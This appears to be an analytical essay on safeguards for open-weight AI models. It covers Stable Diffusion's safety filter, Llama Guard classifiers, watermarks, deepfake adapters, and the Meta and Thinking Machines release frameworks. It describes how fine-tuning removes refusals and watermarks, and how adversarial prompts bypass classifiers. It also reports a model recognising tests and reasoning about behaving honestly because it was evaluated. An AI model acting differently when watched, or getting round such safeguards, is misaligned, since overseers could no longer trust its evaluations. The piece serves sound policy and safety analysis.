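Publishing the base models might have helped fewer researchers than one would expect. Lambert says the gpt-oss models are awkward to experiment with because of their mixture-of-experts design and heavily rounded weights. He considers dense base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters the most useful for research, and he expected researchers to keep relying almost entirely on Qwen.

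OpenAI did let researchers read the models' unedited reasoning, which few had been able to do with its earlier models. It avoided training the models directly on what that reasoning should look like, so that researchers could test whether reading it helps detect misbehaviour. But to study how post-training changes a model's weights, researchers need a family whose base models are public, such as Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's methods may have different effects.

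## Stable Diffusion and Llama Guard: safeguards shipped as separate parts

OpenAI trained gpt-oss's refusals into its weights. Other developers publish a safeguard as a separate program or network alongside the model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022, came with a filter for the images it generated. Since 2023, Meta has published Llama Guard, a classifier that checks a language model's prompts and responses. Kyutai and Mistral removed a part that voice cloning needed, but a release with a separate safeguard contains the whole ability, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run the safeguard.

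### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture that fits a prompt. Before the software shows the picture, the safety checker uses CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with captions, to turn it into a vector v. CLIP's training brings a picture's vector close to that of a fitting caption, so the vector for a word such as "nudity" can represent many different pictures.

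The checker stores 17 of these text vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each with its own threshold tᵢ. It blacks out the picture if, for any i,

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − δ.

The cosine measures similarity, as in the tests of cloned voices. Normally δ is zero, but it rises if the picture is close to any of three other vectors the checker stores, which represent "special care" concepts. A higher δ lowers all 17 thresholds, which makes the filter stricter.

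The checker is separate from the image model and judges finished pictures, so the developers could add it without retraining the model. According to Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, the first release, for researchers only, had no checker until three days before the full public release. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave the checker out.

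Rando and colleagues audited the undocumented filter in version 1.4. The public code contained the 17 vectors but not the words they represented, because the developers wanted to spare users the explicit terms. The team computed CLIP vectors for a long list of candidate words and compared them with the stored ones. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts described children.

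The filter therefore did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children, because a special-care match only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts. It also put no limits on realistic pictures of real people, and it missed some of the sexual images it was supposed to block.

The filter also blocked some harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts. It rejected none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", apparently because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored concepts. These tests are small and informal, and the audit gives no overall error rate. The gap in coverage is much better established because it follows from the list of concepts.

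The missing documentation mattered most to people who wanted a filter. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion had no way to know that it needed another safeguard to catch violence. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. Rando and colleagues recommended full documentation for future safeguards. They also thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter.

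### How Llama Guard classifies a conversation

Llama Guard is itself a language model. For the first version, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to read a written policy and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the categories of the policy that the text violates. Its score is the probability of the first word,

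s = P("unsafe" | policy, conversation),

so a deployer can choose how high s must be before the software blocks a message.

Llama Guard classifies requests and answers separately. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe request. The assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, and Llama Guard marks that answer as criminal planning. The moderation services available at the time did not distinguish between requests and answers.

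A deployer can also change the policy by rewriting it in the model's input. To teach the model to follow whatever policy it received, the team sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe". The dataset had only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and the team reserved a quarter of them for testing.

The team measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.728 for Perspective, a tool for spotting abusive comments. This test favours Llama Guard because Meta labelled it under the same policy it used for training. On ToxicChat, which none of the three had trained on, the scores were 0.626, 0.588 and 0.532. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service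 0.856. Adding a few examples to the policy text raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

### What a current classifier catches

Meta released Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that processes text and images, in April 2025. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, by deleting all the experts except the one that every token uses and fine-tuning what remained. The model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists 14 categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, privacy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. SecurityWeek reported that Meta released it with other protection tools to help open-source developers build more secure applications. One of these tools, LlamaFirewall, coordinates several classifiers and checks for insecure code and for instructions hidden in the material a model processes.

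The table shows Meta's results for filtering a model's answers. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that the classifier flags with the share of flagged answers that are unsafe.

| Type of input | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | F1 | Change in share caught since Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
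| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers in English, of which 100 are unsafe. At these rates, the filter would block 69 of the unsafe answers and 1,089 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 94% of the answers it blocked would be safe. The real proportion could be much lower, since Meta weighted every category equally and the test may contain many borderline cases. Still, an operator that simply turned the filter on might annoy many customers.

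The filter is more useful as a second layer behind refusal training. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and the filter misses 31% of those answers, the share that reaches the user is

0.02 × 0.31 ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes the two safeguards fail independently. A disguised request might get past both, and Meta warns that adversarial prompts may bypass the classifier or alter its output.

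Deployers can check requests, answers or both. In some internal tests, Meta found that checking requests reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also caused more refusals overall. Checking only the answers lets the language model try to handle a risky question safely. Meta publishes no figures for this comparison, so the classifier scores are the best available indication of what a deployer gains.

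Other developers have released similar tools. Qwen (2025) introduced Qwen3Guard, which assigns risk levels to prompts and responses. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes an open-weight, 3-billion-parameter classifier for text and images, which the company says outperforms models up to seven times its size.

Newer classifiers also check what AI agents do with tools, since an agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes four such models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, that look for dangerous operations, stolen information and malicious code. In fast mode, they check a sample in 45 to 57 milliseconds. Their developers report F1 scores above 94% on three multilingual test sets. These are the developers' own tests and cover different risks from Llama Guard 4's, so the scores don't show that SingGuard is better at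 the same job.

Deployers can extend these tools with little additional training. SingGuard's developers add a category by training a small output layer and leaving the rest of the classifier unchanged. When they added such layers to Llama Guard 3, its F1 on their multilingual test of requests rose by 17.6 points. Help Net Security calls Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model, although Meta has since released a newer version.

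These classifiers are open-weight models too, and the first Llama Guard had no safety training for use as a chatbot. Inan and colleagues warned that it might produce unethical or unsafe text if someone used it that way. Outside testers found no risks beyond those of the Llama 2 model Meta had already published.

### Watermarks after generation and inside the decoder

A watermark is a pattern in an image or recording that a detector can find but people can't notice. It may help people recognise a fake, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to use techniques such as watermarks or metadata, as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt note in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025).

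AudioSeal, which Meta released on the same day as Chameleon, adds its watermark after the audio is generated. One network adds a faint signal to the recording, and another checks for that signal at each moment, so AudioSeal can find a few seconds of generated speech inside a longer genuine recording. Meta says detection is up to 485 times faster than with earlier methods. Meta also says it includes similar watermarks in speech samples from two of its other models, SeamlessM4T v2 and Audiobox.

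Using AudioSeal to watermark a downloadable speech model's output has the same weakness as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The watermarking is a separate step, and the generator works just as well without it. Kyutai gave this as a reason for withholding its voice encoder instead of relying on a watermark.

Stable Signature puts the watermark into the image model's own weights. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, fine-tuned the decoder that produces the final pixels, so that every picture it makes carries a fixed 48-bit message. The training minimises

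loss = (errors in the message read by the detector) + λ × (visible change to the picture),

where λ sets the balance between the two. A developer can give each customer a decoder with a different message, then work out whose copy produced a picture.

To test a picture, the detector reads 48 bits and counts how many agree with the message. An ordinary picture should match each bit about half the time, so the chance that it matches at least 41 of them is

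Σᵢ₌₄₁⁴⁸ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about three in ten million, if the bits are independent. The detector can therefore tolerate several errors caused by cropping or compression without often accusing an ordinary picture.

Users can't avoid this watermark by skipping a step, because the same weights produce both the picture and the watermark. But they can change those weights by fine-tuning. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the decoder until the watermark disappeared, and the pictures kept their quality. Fine-tuning removes trained refusals in much the same way. A watermarking decoder also achieves little if the developer has already published an unmarked one for the same model.

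Ordinary customisation is less of a threat to the watermark, because people who adapt an image model to a new style or subject usually train the denoising network and leave the decoder alone. The watermark should survive in their versions unless they try to remove it, so Stable Signature might help trace pictures from careless users. For both methods, a missing watermark is poor evidence that a picture or recording is genuine, since most generators have never used that watermark.

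### Deepfake versions of open image models

To study how people adapt open image models to depict real individuals, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where users share such adaptations, for models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

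Four fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

Users can share B and A as a small separate file. According to the descriptions and guides that Hawkins and colleagues examined, training can take as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. It takes so little because the original model can already draw people, and the adapter adds only one person's appearance.

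The researchers then labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of open models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, of whom 96% were women. None of the descriptions on Hugging Face mentioned the person's consent. Deepfakes made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. By December 2024, they made up 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues think the arrival of Flux that August made deepfakes more accessible.

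Many of the models seemed intended for sexual images, though their creators rarely advertised this. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai's rules banned suggestive pictures of real people from the site but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so uploaders could follow the letter of the rules by choosing harmless example pictures.

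For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images with the models. They counted files and downloads, so their figures don't show how many deepfakes people made or how many users had left the safety checker on. This makes the study weak evidence about how often people disable filters, though Hawkins and colleagues do write that filters are often ineffective for open models. The study is strong evidence of demand for a use that Stable Diffusion's checker was badly designed to prevent, since none of the checker's 17 concepts covers a realistic picture of a clothed person who never agreed to appear in it.

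After a release, hosting sites may have more influence than the original developer. The researchers found 799 deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai but only 11 on Hugging Face, which forbids content published without the consent of the people it depicts. The two sites attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the difference. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Uploading was fairly concentrated, as 2,804 accounts uploaded all the celebrity models and one user uploaded 975 of them. Banning a few accounts could therefore reduce a site's supply, though people could still share files privately.

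### Protection for deployers and their users

In a paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The problems concern training data, resistance to tampering, tests that include tampering, gradual release, and methods of tracing models after release. The list excludes safeguards that are trivial to disable, such as filters, but Casper and colleagues call these tools "very valuable" to release with a model. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

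A published filter can still restrict the many people who use an open-weight model through a website or app that someone else runs, because they can't change the software on the operator's computers. If a school runs a chatbot behind Llama Guard, a pupil can try to trick the classifier but can't remove it. The school has the same control over its pupils' use that a company has when it runs a closed model such as Meta's Muse Spark.

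Most such deployers want the filter to work. A business doesn't want its assistant to insult customers or encourage self-harm, and it may not be able to afford to build its own classifier. Llama Guard considerably reduces this cost. When Inan and colleagues adapted it to the ToxicChat policy using 20% of the training data, it matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

Filters also help people who run a model at home and don't want to see certain images. Rando and colleagues note that children were among Stable Diffusion's users. If the standard software includes the filter, a family gets some protection without having to set anything up, although nobody seems to have measured how many home users leave it on.

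The size of these benefits depends on the filter's quality. A deployer that knows which categories Llama Guard covers can add another tool for the rest, whereas Stable Diffusion's early users had to guess what its filter covered. A deployer may also turn the filter off if its customers keep losing harmless answers or holiday pictures to false alarms.

These benefits don't extend to the victims of deepfakes, because the person who downloads an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate also decides whether the filter runs.

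## Meta's Muse models: refusals in a closed service and in downloadable weights

Between April and October 2026, Meta released its Muse Spark language model first in its own assistant, then to outside developers through an API, and finally as a download. When Meta runs the model, it can add filters and monitoring. People who download the weights run the model without those controls, so a safety rating for the service may not hold for their copies. Meta's rules for releasing models let it count trained refusals as reducing risk, and the 2026 version sets no separate threshold for published weights.

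### What changed in Meta's framework

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In each area, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then rated a model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system.

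| Level | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Develop only with mitigations. |
| High | The model gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
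| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor, and "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor. The second test is easier to meet, so a model can reach the critical level sooner than before. The required responses at each level have become less strict. At the high level, the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds, because version 1.1 also called for Meta to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. Still, the older wording made keeping the model private the default.

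Version 2 counts open release as deployment. Meta can therefore publish the weights of a model rated high risk before safeguards, provided it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The threshold table does not restrict such models to closed services.

Meta also changed its test for which outcomes count. Under version 1.1, an outcome counted only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources. Version 2 adds "but without access to general-purpose AI" to that condition. This partly answers the objection to Kyutai's and OpenAI's arguments about added risk, since earlier AI models no longer raise the baseline. But uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, still include those models in the baseline. Meta defines such a study as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so a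 new model would still look safer once similar ones were available.

### Ratings before and after safeguards

Under version 2, Meta normally rates a model before adding safeguards. Its testers may use a version trained never to refuse, and they give it tools that people could combine with the released model. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it further trains the test version in the hazardous subject to estimate the most the model could do. This resembles OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

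The cybersecurity rules show how the rating works. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, it rates moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and doesn't deploy it until it has completed harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several computers with ordinary defences. The first test is fairly strict. If a model has probability p of solving a challenge in one attempt, its chance of solving it in ten independent attempts is

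1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. For open-weight releases, Meta also measures these abilities after fine-tuning.

Meta then adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the initial rating, and either can approve deployment.

A model can pass this process because it is too weak to help much with a catastrophe, even after further training, so removing its refusals does little extra harm. A capable model can also pass because its safeguards work, but that justifies releasing its weights only if the safeguards still work on other people's computers. Meta recognises this in principle. When it tests safeguards for a closed service, it considers attackers who can only send prompts, but for open weights it would also consider people who can change the model "through continued training".

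### The 80% and 40% criterion

Version 2 gives an example of what Meta accepts as adequate safeguards against biological misuse. It uses BioTIER, a test made up of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time under normal conditions, and at least 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio".

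These are undemanding numbers. If each request had an independent 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tried five wordings of the same question would get at least one such answer with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

If each attack works 60% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would be 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse another. An answer that counts as unsafe may also be wrong or useless to a novice. Meta calls the figures illustrative and also expects evidence from other tests. Even so, a model could satisfy the example while answering most dangerous requests under attack.

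The 40% figure could also apply to each attack separately or, more strictly, count only the requests that the model refuses under every attack. Meta doesn't specify which. Suppose a test contains ten requests, and the model refuses only requests 1 to 4 under one attack and only requests 5 to 8 under another. It meets the 40% mark against each attack separately, but someone who tries both can get answers to all ten requests.

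The framework doesn't list the attacks either, but Meta promises to name and justify them in each model's report. The passage about continued training suggests that fine-tuning should be one of them when Meta plans to publish weights, but the biology criterion doesn't mention fine-tuning. Meta sets no separate figure for open-weight releases, though it says it may raise the threshold if a model's abilities or deployment context increase the risk.

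Whether the set includes fine-tuning matters far more than whether the pass mark is 40% or 60%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a few steps of fine-tuning cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of safe answers to well below 40%. OpenAI used fine-tuning to remove nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Judging by these results, a model that relies on refusal training would probably fail Meta's criterion if the tests included even a short fine-tuning attack. If the tests leave out fine-tuning, a pass is weak evidence about what people can do with the published weights.

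Filtering the pretraining data might let a model pass legitimately. Meta counts safe responses as well as refusals, and a model that never learned a protocol might give a useless answer even after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. To work, the filter would have to be much more thorough than OpenAI's was for gpt-oss.

### Muse Spark as a service

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it adopted version 2. Meta said it had tested the model extensively because the model's scientific abilities could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. It credited the model's strong refusals in biology and chemistry to filtered pretraining data, safety training and guardrails in the surrounding system. Fortune (2026) reported a refusal rate of 98% on one bioweapons benchmark, above the 80% in Meta's example.

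Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the residual risk was acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", the company's assistant. This conclusion covers the model together with the service around it, and the table separates the two.

| Safeguard | In Meta's service | In downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | The model lacks some hazardous knowledge unless a user supplies it | The same gaps remain, but people can try to fill them with further training |
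| Safety training | The model refuses many harmful requests | The model refuses until someone fine-tunes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Meta runs them, and users can't remove them | The person running the model decides whether to use any |
| Monitoring, rate limits and identity checks | Meta can notice abuse and block an account | Meta has no view of use on private computers |

Version 2 lists filters, rate limits, monitoring and identity checks as possible measures for a model with dangerous cyber abilities. It also commits Meta to monitoring, after deployment, how well safeguards against biological misuse work. Meta can use what it learns to block a new attack for everyone using its own service at once, but it can't do this for downloaded copies.

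Test scores may also be an unreliable guide to refusals in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. A high score on an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence of how such a model behaves outside tests, though the finding doesn't show that its biology refusals depended on recognising a test.

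Meta later made the model more widely available without giving up control of it. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes giving outside developers access through an API that supports tool use. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Meta found that this extra reasoning did not change the model's risk levels. Someone with the weights could build a similar system and run more copies for longer, which is one reason to test an open model with ample computing resources.

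By May, Meta had decided not to publish Muse Spark's weights because of possible chemical and biological misuse, according to PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns*. The page is an automated summary of a single source, so the evidence for Meta's reasoning is weak. The decision would still make sense if Meta thought the risk was acceptable in its assistant but too high in a download, which would lack the assistant's filters and monitoring. That would mean Meta did not yet consider data filtering and trained refusals sufficient by themselves.

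Meta kept the first version closed, but in April The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* relayed an Axios report that Meta would eventually open some versions after a safety review. According to the report, Meta would keep certain components and its largest models private.

Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model, in October and kept it closed. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model reached the high level for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. If someone leaked the weights, that lower rating would no longer be reliable, because it assumes safeguards that a leaked copy might not have.

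### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta trained Glimmer partly on the outputs of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. It had also used this technique, called distillation, to train Llama 4 Maverick. Glimmer has a separate image encoder, so Meta could have withheld that part and still published a working text model.

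Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists training to refuse harmful requests and rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. This label can describe a model's risk before safeguards or, as with Muse Wonder, the risk that remains after them. Glimmer's rating would still hold after someone removed its refusals only if it describes the risk before safeguards.

Glimmer's size makes a low rating before safeguards plausible. It may not even count as frontier AI under version 2, which applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or with unusually advanced abilities in a catastrophic risk area. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a 30-billion-parameter model reaches that amount after

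10²⁶ / (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 560 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 on a little over 30 trillion. Glimmer would therefore come under the framework only because of its abilities, and a model made to fit on a laptop is unlikely to be among the most dangerous. Meta assessed it in all three risk areas anyway.

The compute limit is becoming less useful as a warning sign. Fortune reported Meta's claim that its new methods matched Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, later models can become more dangerous without exceeding the limit, so the framework has to rely on tests of what they can do.

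Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute it. A Hugging Face user, arpecious (2026), has since put up a page, *Optime 30B*, that has Glimmer's model card under a different model name. The licence allows such renaming, so anyone tracing copies of an open-weight model has to account for it.

### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, within weeks. It did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had moved on to Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the download is based on version 1.2, though it differs from the model Meta had been running.

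The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. It can process images, sound and video but answers only in text.

Meta gave the model more safety training before publishing it, because open weights "carry their own considerations". Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cites SiliconANGLE's explanation that this training was meant to prepare the model for use outside the controls of Meta's services. Meta seems to have tried to make up for the missing filters and monitoring by making the model itself refuse more reliably.

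The additional refusal training should help with many users, including customers of the companies that host Muse Spark Open and people who run it at home without modifying it. But it is still suppression, and the experiments on other models give little reason to expect it to survive determined fine-tuning.

The model's size probably won't protect its refusals either. Hardware that holds 816 billion parameters is too expensive for most people to buy, but they can rent it for a short fine-tuning run. OpenAI had little trouble fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, which is about a seventh of the size. PyTorch's announcement also describes software for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open. Businesses need such tools to adapt the model to their work, and publishing them is not reckless, since similar software already exists. But with these tools available, Meta has to treat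 further training as a normal use of the release.

Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the numbers in version 2 may no longer apply. Meta said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that the results showed strong safeguards. It pointed readers to the model card for details and promised a full evaluation report soon.

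The announcement doesn't give the model's rating before safeguards, so readers can't tell from it whether the model rated moderate or lower even after fine-tuning on hazardous subjects, or whether Meta relied on safety training to lower a high rating.

A low rating before safeguards would be slightly surprising, since Meta had earlier been cautious about Muse Spark and version 1.2 is newer and probably more capable. However, Meta may have tested 1.2 more thoroughly or filtered its data better. Other open-weight models had also advanced. In one coding test that Meta published, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85, according to Arab48. If Kimi K3 were also ahead in biology, the release would add little to what people could already download, but a coding score is poor evidence of that.

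The timing of the full report matters too. Under version 2, Meta would publish a report "in a timely manner" around each release and update it when a closed model became open. A report on a closed service can still be useful a few weeks late, because Meta can restrict the service if readers find a serious mistake, but Meta can't withdraw the weights of Muse Spark Open if readers find one in that model's report.

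The licence does little to prevent misuse. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. Smaller developers can use the model freely and train other models on its outputs. These terms mainly protect Meta from commercial competitors and, like Chameleon's terms, can't stop someone from retraining a private copy.

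### Meta's case for openness

In both versions of the framework, Meta argues that open weights make models easier to understand and let people outside the company check its assessments. This is a strong argument, because outsiders needed published weights to discover how quickly Chameleon regained image generation and how little fine-tuning it takes to remove Llama's refusals. Researchers can now test Muse Spark Open in the same way, whereas an API usually lets them see only how the model responds to prompts. They can also use the weights to build better safeguards for later models.

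In an essay published alongside Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg added a political argument that advanced AI should be widely distributed, writing that "an extreme concentration of power seems inherently problematic" as a path to safety. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that he treats a balance of power that favours people as the basis for managing AI's risks. He also warned that falling behind in AI could become a larger national security problem than individual risks from its development. He argued that the United States should ease restrictions on training data and distillation while keeping its export controls on advanced chips.

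The argument about power is strongest where defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. A software company can run an open model on its own code and fix flaws before criminals find them, without sending that code to a rival. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because one small group could cause enormous harm and a new vaccine takes time to develop, test and distribute. The balance of power also concerns who controls AI in general, so it can justify releasing a model whose worst-case abilities are modest without justifying releasing every model.

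Meta's practice is more cautious than Zuckerberg's language. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Keeping Muse Wonder closed while releasing an older model gives Meta time to watch for misuse and learn how its safeguards fail. It also leaves the strongest model under one company's control, which Zuckerberg warns against. The delay between closed and open release is useful for safety only if Meta uses it to find out what Spark 1.2 can do after determined fine-tuning, because Meta can't learn that from users who can only send prompts.

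## Inkling and the dispute over counting refusals as risk mitigation

Inkling is the first language model from Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company published the weights on 15 July 2026 and explained its safety reasoning about two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Thinking Machines assumed that refusals would not last once outsiders had the weights, so it also tested versions of the model that it had trained to comply. Meta's framework, by contrast, lets trained refusals lower a model's risk rating. A model with dangerous knowledge could therefore pass under Meta's framework but fail under one that ignores refusals.

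### What Thinking Machines tested

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and comes with an Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). It accepts text, images and sound. A second model, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Thinking Machines announced both models on the same day but held back the smaller one's weights until it had finished testing. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus. The company runs Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models, so it clearly expected people to retrain Inkling.

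Thinking Machines states in its post that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". To test the models without refusals, it fine-tuned variants of both to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of offensive hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no new uplift, meaning no help beyond what people could already get, and were comparable to other open-weight models.

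The company also tested the ordinary models on direct requests for harmful content, on tasks that involve tools, and on pairs of similar-looking harmful and innocent prompts. The paired prompts covered 17 languages and combined text, images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, and those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

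Thinking Machines gives no scores for these tests. It does not name the models it used for comparison, report how many examples and how much computing power went into the variants, or define how large an increase in risk would count as "material". Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI companies. The company asked a sensible question, but readers can't check its answer without repeating the tests on the public weights.

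The company describes variants trained to comply, but it doesn't say whether it also taught them more about weapons or hacking, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. A model that has only stopped refusing may be less dangerous than one that a capable group has trained further. It is also unclear whether the rival models in the comparison still refused. If they did, the comparison would exaggerate the risk that Inkling adds, as OpenAI's comparison probably did for gpt-oss.

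### A worked example with 1,000 would-be misusers

Giving a refusal credit means lowering a model's risk rating because the model refuses. How much credit a refusal deserves depends on how many people it stops. The numbers in the following example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

Suppose 1,000 people want a new open-weight model's help with something harmful, and the released version refuses all of them. Suppose 5% of them, or 50 people, can remove the refusals. If they keep their modified copies to themselves, the refusals stop the other 950. Now suppose one of them publishes a copy, and 60% of the other 950 find it and manage to run it. The number of people who get help becomes

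1,000 × [s + (1 − s) × f] = 1,000 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6] = 620,

where s is the share who can remove the refusals themselves and f is the share of the rest who use the published copy. A single upload reduces the number of people stopped from 950 to 380.

Someone will probably upload a copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss. The uploader need not be one of the 1,000, since many hobbyists simply dislike refusals.

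Once a copy is public, s has little effect on the total, which would still be about 600 if only one person in the 1,000 could remove the refusals. A defence that makes removal harder but not impossible therefore does little to stop people who wait for someone else to do it.

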